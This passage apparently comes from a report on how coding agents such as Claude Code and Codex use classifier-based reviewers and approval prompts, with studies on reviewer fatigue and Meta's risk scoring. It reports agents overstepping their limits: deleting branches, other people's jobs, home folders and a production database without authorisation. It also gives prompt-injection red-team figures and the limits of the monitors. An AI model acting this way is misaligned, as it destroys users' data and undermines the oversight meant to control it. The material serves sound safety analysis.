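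Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026) found in *ASPI* that when agents stop to ask for clarification, they can become more vulnerable to instructions planted by an attacker.

HiL-Bench covers only questions about what the user wants, not requests for permission to act.

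## Claude Code and Codex: automated checks in place of most approval prompts

A coding agent also has to determine when it needs permission to act. Anthropic's Claude Code originally required the user's approval before it edited a file or ran a command. OpenAI's Codex required approval before it went online or changed anything outside the project folder. In spring 2026, each company introduced a second AI model that answers most of these approval prompts in the user's place.

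### Why users switch the prompts off

A developer may face dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day, mostly for harmless commands, and the agent can't continue until the developer answers each one. Some developers approve every prompt, while others write rules that allow whole classes of commands or turn the prompts off.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about half (49.5%) of the people who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Five percent allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as permissive, because it covers a script that deletes a database as well as one that counts lines. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the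 prompts switched off.

OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizeable minority of staff let Codex run every command beginning with "python". Other users gave Codex full access to the computer or approved commands they did not understand.

Both companies sell these agents, and customers get more from an agent that can run unattended for hours. The companies therefore had a commercial reason to remove prompts as well as a safety reason.

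### How Claude Code sorts actions

Anthropic calls its system auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes how it handles each action:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that the user has specifically allowed, but auto mode ignores rules broad enough to allow almost any program.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder go ahead, because developers can review them with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of a project.
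3. Most other actions, including shell commands, internet requests and changes to files elsewhere, go to a classifier. This is a language model that decides whether to allow or block the action. It first makes a quick check, answering only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick check says to block, the same model examines the action again and reasons step by step before it decides.

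The first two steps are fixed risk tiers. The last two assess each action separately, as an adaptive system does, but without a person.

The classifier must assess an action by its effects, even if the command looks harmless. For example, if Claude writes a script and then runs it, the classifier checks the script's contents. It applies more than 20 default rules, including rules against destroying or leaking data, weakening security, running untrusted code and interfering with other people's work.

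Many of the rules concern actions that are hard to undo. A command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another, depending on whether the user has unsaved changes. Claude Code therefore now checks for unsaved changes before running certain commands that would discard them, and passes the result to the classifier. This lets the classifier estimate the stakes more accurately than a fixed tier, which would treat the command the same way every time.

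### Authorisation alongside confidence and stakes

The cost rule compares the agent's confidence with the stakes. Auto mode also considers whether the user authorised the action.

In an example based on Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project). Claude listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete all that matched a pattern. Auto mode would block this command because the deletion was irreversible and the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer. In another example, a user said "cancel my job", and Claude tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

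A confidence threshold would stop these deletions only if Claude noticed that it was guessing, and the results on HiL-Bench show that agents often don't. The classifier instead treats everything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user authorises it.

More dangerous actions require more specific permission from the user. A force-push, for example, overwrites the shared history of a project. According to Anthropic, asking Claude to "clean up the repo" does not authorise one, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. Anthropic's *Permission modes* adds that telling Claude it can force-push is not enough unless the user names the branch, and that an approval normally covers one action.

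Users can also forbid actions. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks every push until the user lifts the ban, even if Claude decides that the reason for it no longer applies. The ban exists only in the conversation, so it can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends writing a permanent rule when the ban has to hold.

The classifier has instructions never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets or private code to outsiders, even if the user permits them in the conversation. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

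Anthropic's tests show why the classifier needs the user's messages as input. A version that received only Claude's actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested, because it could not distinguish a requested deletion from an unrequested one.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier Claude's messages and the results of Claude's actions. This made the classifier worse at catching overreaching actions, possibly because Claude's account of what it was doing influenced the decision. The final version receives the user's messages and Claude's actions, so its decisions don't take into account any confidence that Claude expresses.

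Authorisation overlaps with confidence, since an explicit request makes it more likely that the user wants the action. But a user can explicitly ask to delete a colleague's job without having the right to do so.

### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route instead of trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code starts showing approval prompts again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action.

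A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry and doesn't interrupt the user. Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, at which an agent doing only harmless work would take about 5,000 actions to be blocked 20 times. In practice, though, false alarms cluster, so three blocks in a row can happen quickly. For example, a classifier that doesn't recognize a company's own server may block every upload to it.

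In March, Claude Code ended a run that reached the limit if no user was present to answer a prompt. According to the current documentation, it now refuses the blocked action and lets Claude continue working. The limit then no longer stops an agent that keeps attempting dangerous actions, although the classifier still checks each attempt.

Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. This could make Claude more likely to guess when information is missing. The classifier will not catch a wrong guess about what the user wanted if the resulting edit stays inside the project folder.

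### A 17% miss rate on 52 cases

Anthropic published three tests of the classifier in March 2026:

| Test | Quick check only | Quick check, then reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Claude at Anthropic: harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning check removes most of the false alarms, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the quick check would have stopped.

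The 52 overreaching actions came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action or someone had later identified it as a problem. The 17% miss rate means the classifier missed about nine of them. Because there are so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also tuned the quick check on these cases, so the classifier may do worse on new ones. The test doesn't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

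The misses matter more if Claude attempts dangerous actions more often. If one in 1,000 actions is dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions the classifier would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, so about five in six blocks would be false alarms.

At that rate, the reasoning check prevents about 800 needless blocks for each additional dangerous action it lets through. This is worthwhile if the additional dangerous action does less than about 800 times as much harm as a needless block. A needless block only leads to a retry, so losing a draft may fall below that threshold, but deleting a customer database does not.

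In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no version that did more good than harm.

Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had switched the prompts off and so had no check, but as "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

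### From an option to the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an optional research preview for one type of subscription, and recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. A later version of Claude Code made it the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code, with exceptions such as organisations that use the settings for health data.

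A similar option is available outside programming. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a mode for Claude's browser extension that blocks actions it classifies as unsafe and pauses to ask the user when necessary.

In March, users had to choose auto mode, which Anthropic meant mainly for those who would otherwise have run without checks. It is now the default, so careful users get it too, unless they have already set another mode or switch it off. Anthropic justifies the change partly with its own study of 1,053 paid testers, who caught far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did.

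Anthropic had also strengthened the classifier by August, for example by adding rules about who may receive confidential data. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, then tested it again after Anthropic made changes in response to the results. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had seen some of the attacks between the tests, but the classifier also improved on attacks that Apollo had withheld. The August post doesn't include a new miss rate for real overreaching actions, so it is unclear how much the 17% has changed.

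In the same post, Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, included a block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode "is doing real work", but false alarms alone could explain the figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block.

Staff at both companies use these checks. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic employees saying that almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. Trębacz and colleagues report that most use of the Codex desktop app within OpenAI, measured by the amount of text processed, runs with OpenAI's version of the check.

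### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's version, Auto-review, starts from a sandbox. By default, Codex can read files, edit those in the project folder and run local commands, but it has no internet access. The operating system enforces these limits, and Codex must request approval to go beyond them.

With Auto-review on, the request goes to a second Codex agent instead of the user. Trębacz and colleagues say the two are separate because an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat an approval requirement as one more obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run. When they published their results in April 2026, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 with low reasoning effort.

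OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains how the reviewer combines stakes with authorisation:

| Risk of the action | Decision |
|---|---|
| Low or medium | Allow, if the policy permits it |
| High | Allow only if the user has given enough authorisation and no rule forbids it |
| Critical | Deny |

In the cost rule, higher stakes require more confidence. Here they require more authorisation, and at the highest level no amount is enough.

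According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex receives the reason for a denial and must either find a substantially safer alternative or stop and ask the user. Codex ends its current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten denials among the last 50 reviews in that turn. A user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and can still deny it.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user in manual mode. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

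These proportions vary with the task and the sandbox settings. If the reviewer receives too many routine requests, OpenAI advises companies to adjust the sandbox first, for example by adding a folder that Codex regularly needs. Clearer limits reduce the number of decisions without making the reviewer more lenient.

In tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. If it did equally well in real use, and all seven denials in the snapshot were justified, it would have wrongly approved fewer than one of the 713 requests. But synthetic cases may be easier to recognise than real ones, and the post does not give the number of synthetic cases tested. The reviewer also never examines actions inside the sandbox, where Codex can still damage the project's files.

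False alarms are also hard to measure. In a sample of requests that OpenAI's employees had approved, the reviewer approved 99.1%. If some employees had approved dangerous requests without reading them, a few of the remaining 0.9% were correct denials.

### GPT-5.6 and the deleted files

In July 2026, several users reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model had deleted their data. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a personal blog, collects the reports. Matt Shumer, chief executive of OthersideAI, said the model had wiped nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup task. The developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database, the live data behind a service, after the model ran destructive tests without being told to.

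OpenAI investigated a handful of reports about deleted files. According to OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), deletions most often happened when users had given Codex full access with both the sandbox and Auto-review off. The model tried to create a temporary folder by changing the setting that tells programs where the user's home folder is, then deleted the home folder by mistake.

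Asking the user only when the model was unsure would probably not have prevented this, because the model appears to have mistaken the home folder for a temporary one. The sandbox should have stopped the deletion, since a home folder normally lies outside the project folder. Codex would then have had to request approval, and the reviewer could have compared the deletion with what the user asked for.

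In Lemos's case, authorisation was the main problem. Deleting data can be a legitimate part of a test, but nobody had asked for this test or agreed to run it on live data.

Vaughan claims that no reported deletion happened with the sandbox or approval prompts on. Sottiaux said only that deletions were most common without them. These reports don't show how much the checks reduce the risk, because the number of people using each setting is unknown.

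### How the two checks compare

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Goes ahead without review | Read-only actions and edits in the project folder | Anything the sandbox allows |
| Information for the reviewer | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Also the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions |
| Overreaching actions caught | 83% of 52 real cases | 90.3% of synthetic cases |
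| Limit on repeated blocks | Three in a row or 20 in total, then approval prompts | Three in a row or ten of the last 50, then the turn ends |
| Default | On | Off |

The two catch rates do not show that Codex has the better check. They come from different kinds of cases, and Anthropic's small sample is consistent with a catch rate of roughly 70% to 91%, a range that just includes Codex's 90.3%.

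Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to compare the agents directly by testing whether malicious content in what they read could make them act against the user. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode on. With Auto-review on, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol.

But even without auto mode, only 0.09% of attempts against the Claude models succeeded, or about two in 2,160, so the test provides little evidence of how much auto mode adds. Auto-review reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, which is clearer evidence that the check helps. The test excluded the safeguards in both companies' own browser tools, and OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

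The companies also differ in their defaults. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese version of its permissions guide, recommends manual approval for most tasks. Desktop app users have to enable Auto-review in the settings before they can select it.

### Is a person still in the loop?

Neither Claude Code nor Codex now requires a person's approval before most actions take effect, so neither counts as human-in-the-loop for those actions. The user still sets the task, and another developer may review the finished code.

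These systems are also an unusual form of adaptive human involvement. Auto mode mainly brings in a person after repeated blocks, which are a poor measure of how risky any one action is. An agent that attempts one catastrophic action and then finds another route may never trigger a prompt, while one that is blocked three times from uploading a harmless file will.

The check can instead pass difficult cases to a person. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* describes an automatic reviewer that decides most requests and sends those it cannot safely approve to a human. Snowflake's *Permission modes* says that users of the data company's coding agent see the normal approval prompt if the classifier fails or takes too long. Claude Code, by contrast, denies the action if the classifier returns no verdict.

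The errors Anthropic found are a reason to ask the user more often. The classifier usually detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action, which the user could have clarified. Claude Code could show a prompt whenever an action is dangerous and permission for it depends on interpreting what the user said.

The difficulty is keeping such prompts rare. Of every 10,000 harmless actions, the quick check flags about 850, and the reasoning check clears about 810 of those. Showing the user all 850 would bring back many of the interruptions auto mode was meant to remove. Asking only about actions that the reasoning check classifies as dangerous but authorised would produce fewer prompts, though Anthropic's March post does not include a count of them.

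Both companies warn against relying on the automated check alone. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review does not guarantee security. OpenAI's testers found that it sometimes approved commands it should have refused, and it is not designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

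The cost rule shows when a human review is still worthwhile after an automated check. Let *m* be the share of errors that the automated check misses and *d*, as before, the share that the person catches. The person can only prevent losses that the automated check would have let through, so a review pays when

*p* < 1 − *c*/(*dmL*).

With a miss rate of 17%, the automated check affects this threshold as much as cutting the stakes to about a sixth. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of being wrong, and a careful review costs $5 and catches 90% of errors. If an error would cost $1,000, the review prevents an expected loss of $9 without the check but only about $1.50 with it, which is less than the review costs. If an error would cost $100,000, the review still prevents an expected loss of about $150 with the check in place.

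This calculation assumes that the user is as good at catching the errors the classifier misses as the ones it catches. The user may be more likely to catch an error when the classifier has misjudged their consent, which would make the review more useful.

A Claude Code user can write a rule that requires a prompt for particular commands, such as publishing code, while auto mode handles the rest. OpenAI limits the damage a Codex error can do at the company. According to OpenAI (2026), its administrators require employees to run Codex inside the sandbox, and employees cannot change that setting.

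## How many dangerous actions do human approvers catch?

In the August 2026 study that Anthropic cites as a reason for making auto mode the default, 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among ordinary approval prompts. They refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

The cost rule needs a figure like this for *d*, the share of errors the reviewer catches. Most of the refund examples with an imperfect clerk used an assumed value of one half.

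### One planted command per tester

Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

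The testers refused 143 of the commands and the check blocked 937. The check blocked 800 that a tester approved, and testers refused only six that the check allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. These counts show what different ways of combining the two would have achieved:

| Who decides | Dangerous commands stopped | Share of 1,053 |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 143 | 13.6% |
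| The check alone | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either one can block | 943 | 89.6% |
| The check flags a command, then the person decides | 137 | 13.0% |

Adding a human veto to the check raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. The last row matters more for adaptive designs because it describes escalation, in which software flags a risky action and a person makes the final decision. If the testers had judged flagged commands as they judged unflagged ones, escalation would have reduced the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89% with the check alone to 13%. People might well be more careful if they knew the check had flagged a command, but the study did not test this.

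The testers also did worse on the commands that the check missed, refusing only 5% of them (six of 116), compared with 15% of those it blocked. The earlier formula for human review after an automated check assumed that these rates were equal. With the study's figures, an agent that is 99% sure of an action should ask for a $5 review after the check only if an error would cost more than about $88,000.

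That calculation may underestimate real users, who know what they agreed to and can correct a classifier that misjudges their consent. The testers had no project of their own, so they lacked this knowledge.

### The cost rule with a 13.6% reviewer

With *d* = 0.136, a $5 review is never worthwhile for a $20 error, because even if the error were certain, the review would save only $2.72 on average. A review can pay for itself only when an error costs more than about $37. For the $5,000 chairs, the threshold is about 99.3%, compared with 99.9% for a perfect reviewer.

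If the agent is 99% sure about the chairs, the review prevents only $6.80 of the $50 expected loss.

However, a reviewer who catches so little is probably not spending $5 worth of time on each prompt. If an answer takes ten seconds and the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, each review costs about 17 cents. At that price, asking about the $20 error is worthwhile whenever the agent is less than about 94% sure. Cheap, careless reviews can therefore be useful for small errors, provided they do not interrupt more valuable work or make the reviewer less attentive to serious prompts.

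The testers became less attentive as the session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's block rate stayed flat. For the chairs at 99% confidence, a $5 review prevents $8.50 of expected loss early in the session but $2.50 late in it, so the claim would be worth reviewing only early on.

Approval fatigue explains only part of the low catch rate, because testers approved five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. The decline later in a session may also reflect differences between people, since testers who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random.

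### How far the study can be trusted

Anthropic sells the product that performed best. The testers also had little reason to care about files in a test environment, and a developer may read a command more closely when it targets their own database. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic also does not report how many different dangerous commands it used. If it used only a few, the 89% largely reflects whether the check recognised those few, and a different selection could change the result.

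The post doesn't report how often the testers or the check blocked harmless commands in this study. A check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands but been useless. In Anthropic's March test, the check blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, so it does not simply block everything, but there is no equivalent figure for the testers. Willison accepts that constant requests for confirmation do not make people behave safely, but points out that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

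The most important limitation for adaptive designs is that the testers saw every prompt. An adaptive system is meant to ask rarely, and about actions that deserve attention. The study measured neither condition, so the 13.6% figure is evidence against approving everything by hand, but only indirect evidence about systems that ask selectively.

### Approval rates and harm in real sessions

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. When Claude instead presents a plan for approval, they reject 39%.

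A high approval rate alone does not show that reviewers are careless. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all actions. The contrast with plans is more informative, because it shows that the same users do object to some requests. The 39% for plans suggests that users engage more when a request concerns their own intentions. It doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger in plans, because they may disagree about what to build or how, and may reject a plan simply to ask for changes.

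People who approve an agent's plan can also miss dangerous actions. Someone who approves a plan to tidy a project, for example, has not reviewed the command that deletes the wrong folder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Actions that scored at least 7 out of 10 for harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, counted as serious.

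Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These figures cannot show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommended that users review high-stakes changes themselves, so manual users may have worked more often on production systems, where mistakes do more harm.

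The flagging could also distort the comparison between modes. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 60 of which contain serious harm. If the pipeline flags 950 manual sessions and 2,500 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, then harmful sessions make up 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automated ones, although both modes are equally dangerous. This could happen if the longer, unattended sessions contained more minor oddities for the pipeline to flag. To rule it out, Anthropic would have to publish the total number of sessions in each mode and how many it flagged. A trial that randomly assigned users to a mode would also deal with the differences between users.

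### Careful people approve without reading too

Independent research suggests that even careful developers can be inattentive to approval prompts. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than others, so awareness of the danger does not seem to be enough to prevent it. The answers were self-reported, and the sample was not representative.

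Approval prompts sometimes give people little information for judging an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80, users had let the agent approve its own actions, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Reading the prompt more carefully would not help unless it described what the script does.

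In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied people who did have the evidence in front of them. They asked 36 participants to each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was wrong but passed the supplied checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 such silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. This is consistent with automation bias, since participants accepted code that had passed the checks. Because reviewers were often confident when they were wrong, a system cannot rely on their confidence to decide whether a case needs a second reviewer, and that confidence needs calibrating as much as the agent's does.

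A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for agents that are usually right, because each correct action gives the reviewer another reason to relax.

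Participants caught 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks. After the researchers showed them how their first solutions had performed, they caught 51% in the last three. Practice could explain part of this gain, but it also suggests that reviewers can do better when they learn what they missed. People who approve real commands rarely get that feedback.

### Asking less often

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated how reviewer fatigue affects the best share of actions to escalate. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, then becomes less reliable with each additional review, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending all 125 test actions to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions let 42% of the dangerous ones through.

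This result follows from the assumed fatigue, not from measurements of people. The assumption also seems to overrate reviewers, since Turan's reviewer starts out perfect and never falls below 20%, while Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% even at the start of a session.

Anthropic's figures imply a limit on how much asking less often can help. Suppose a person's catch rate depends only on how many prompts they have already seen. In a long session, a person who reviews every command catches about 5% of the dangerous ones. A system that asks rarely enough to keep the person at the early rate of 17% does better only if it shows them at least 30% of the dangerous commands. Even if it shows them all of the dangerous commands, they still catch only 17%.

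*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) similarly finds that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. This result comes from simulations with assumed levels of fatigue, and the best approval policy changed with those assumptions.

Selective prompts could also improve people's judgement, an effect these models leave out. If most prompts concern real problems, a person has more reason to read each one. An experiment in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, comes closest to testing this. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

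One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and left the group to decide on the other ten, including all seven that overreached. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Group | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
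|---|---|---|
| Asked about every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| Asked about actions a model selected | 10 | 53.9% |
| Set their own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

In the second group, 70% of the prompts deserved a refusal, compared with 39% in the first, but people blocked no more of the overreaching actions. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that selective asking made people less careful either. With only 18 actions in about 11 minutes, the first group had little time to tire, and the second group was not told in the prompts that a model had selected those actions for review.

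All three groups did much better than Anthropic's testers. The overreaching actions occurred far more often than once per session, and Yan described each one in plain language. The actions were also milder, so people may have approved some of them because they actually wanted them. In the first group, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to.

Participants in the third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that these rules sent back to them. In 56 cases, a participant had earlier said that the assistant should never take the action, but in 24 of those they approved it when asked. A "never" rule would have blocked those 24 actions. Fixed risk tiers that rely on asking can therefore let through actions that users had already ruled out. When a user is sure they don't want an action,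 a firm ban protects them better than a prompt.

Developers have been slow to adopt selective asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that screening adapted to risk was the only kind of approval design that was claimed to combine low fatigue with high security. As of May 2026, it was also the only kind that no production system in the survey used.

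### When a person and an AI do worse together

In the meta-analysis of 106 experiments mentioned earlier, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that combining people and AI tended to improve performance when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI was better.

In Anthropic's study, the check outperformed the testers by a wide margin. Letting the testers overrule the check would probably have caught fewer dangerous commands than using the check alone, as the 13.0% in the table shows. A design in which either the check or a person can block a command catches at least as many dangerous commands as the check alone, though it may also block more harmless ones.

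The Swedish breast cancer trial, in which experienced radiologists often overruled the software, shows that people and software can also work well together. So an adaptive system needs to assess both whether the agent is unsure and whether the person is better than the software at this kind of case.

### Two responses to weak oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people cannot reliably do what oversight policies expect of them, so requiring human oversight can make matters worse by legitimising a flawed system. An agency can answer objections to an algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit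 the justification and evidence to public review.

Applied to an adaptive design, this would mean the refund shop could not count its clerk as a safeguard until it had measured *d*. Until then, it would have to treat *d* as zero and decide whether the agent would be acceptable with nobody watching. If an expected loss of $50 per chair claim is too much, the shop would have to restrict what the agent can pay, because adding an approval prompt would not count as a solution.

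Mitchell and colleagues start from much the same evidence but want to make oversight work. Two of the three work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Their central argument is that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. It goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", which holds that the more a system does by itself, the less practice and awareness its operator has when the system fails.

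Adaptive systems reduce fatigue by asking people less often, but they leave people with only the hardest cases and little knowledge of the ordinary ones. Fern Halper, an industry analyst quoted in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, gives the example of call centres, where software handles the routine calls and staff receive the exceptions without having learned the underlying process. This is Halper's opinion rather than a measured effect, and much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite on skill loss comes from other kinds of automation or from self-reports.

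They propose several changes that would suit an adaptive design:

- The person records their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation.
- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents related changes together, instead of asking about each command.
- Reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI.
- The person who approves an action is not the one who benefits from its approval.
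- The system sometimes plants a known error to see whether the reviewer catches it.

Some of these add interruptions that adaptive designs are meant to remove. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, and warn that employers could use records of reviewers' performance for surveillance.

If developers train an agent to win approval, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent learns to write requests that are easy to approve without checking. Based on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) advise in *Let the Agent Do It?* against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. After a run of approvals, an adaptive system could start asking less often just as its reviewer stops reading the requests.

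Planting errors would help with both problems because it measures *d* directly. Anthropic's study was in effect such a test, with one planted error per person. A company that repeated it with its own reviewers would have the evidence Green asks for, and could use the measured *d* in the cost rule instead of a guess.

To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer catches at least 90% of planted errors, the company needs to see the reviewer catch 29 in a row, which takes about six working weeks at one planted error a day. If the agent asks for help only once a week, daily planted errors would outnumber the real requests, and the reviewer would soon learn that most requests are tests.

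## Meta: a risk score decides which code changes need a human reviewer

Meta lets software approve some code changes so that its engineers can spend their reviewing time on riskier ones. Normally, a colleague reads each change before an engineer merges it into the company's shared code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and attributes more than 80% of the rise to AI agents. The changes people merged also contained about twice as many lines of code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

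Meta's response is RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review ("diff" is Meta's word for a code change). It approves changes that look safe and sends the rest to human reviewers. It examines finished code, unlike the checks on commands in Claude Code and Codex. The evidence on RADAR comes from Meta, which has not released the underlying data.

### A score trained on past incidents

The Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a code change is to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in a live service such as an outage or a serious privacy problem. Small bugs don't count as incidents, so the score reflects how serious an error would be as well as how likely it is.

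In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained several versions of the risk model on 855,282 past changes, 1,981 of which had caused incidents. Experts at Meta had traced each incident to its cause, so the training data were unusually reliable. One version is a statistical formula that uses about a dozen facts, such as how many files a change affects and whether those files were involved in earlier incidents. Another is a language model that reads the code, along with the change's title and test plan.

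The researchers then tested both on 181,052 later changes, including 305 that had caused incidents:

| Changes flagged | Incidents caught by the formula | Incidents caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

With the language model, the riskier half of the changes contained about 270 incidents, or 3 per 1,000 changes. The safer half contained about 35, or 0.4 per 1,000.

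Suppose reviewers had already stopped half of the errors that would have caused incidents, and so had prevented as many incidents as they missed. At these rates and $50 per review, human review would pay for itself if an incident cost more than about $17,000 in the riskier half of changes, or about $130,000 in the safer half.

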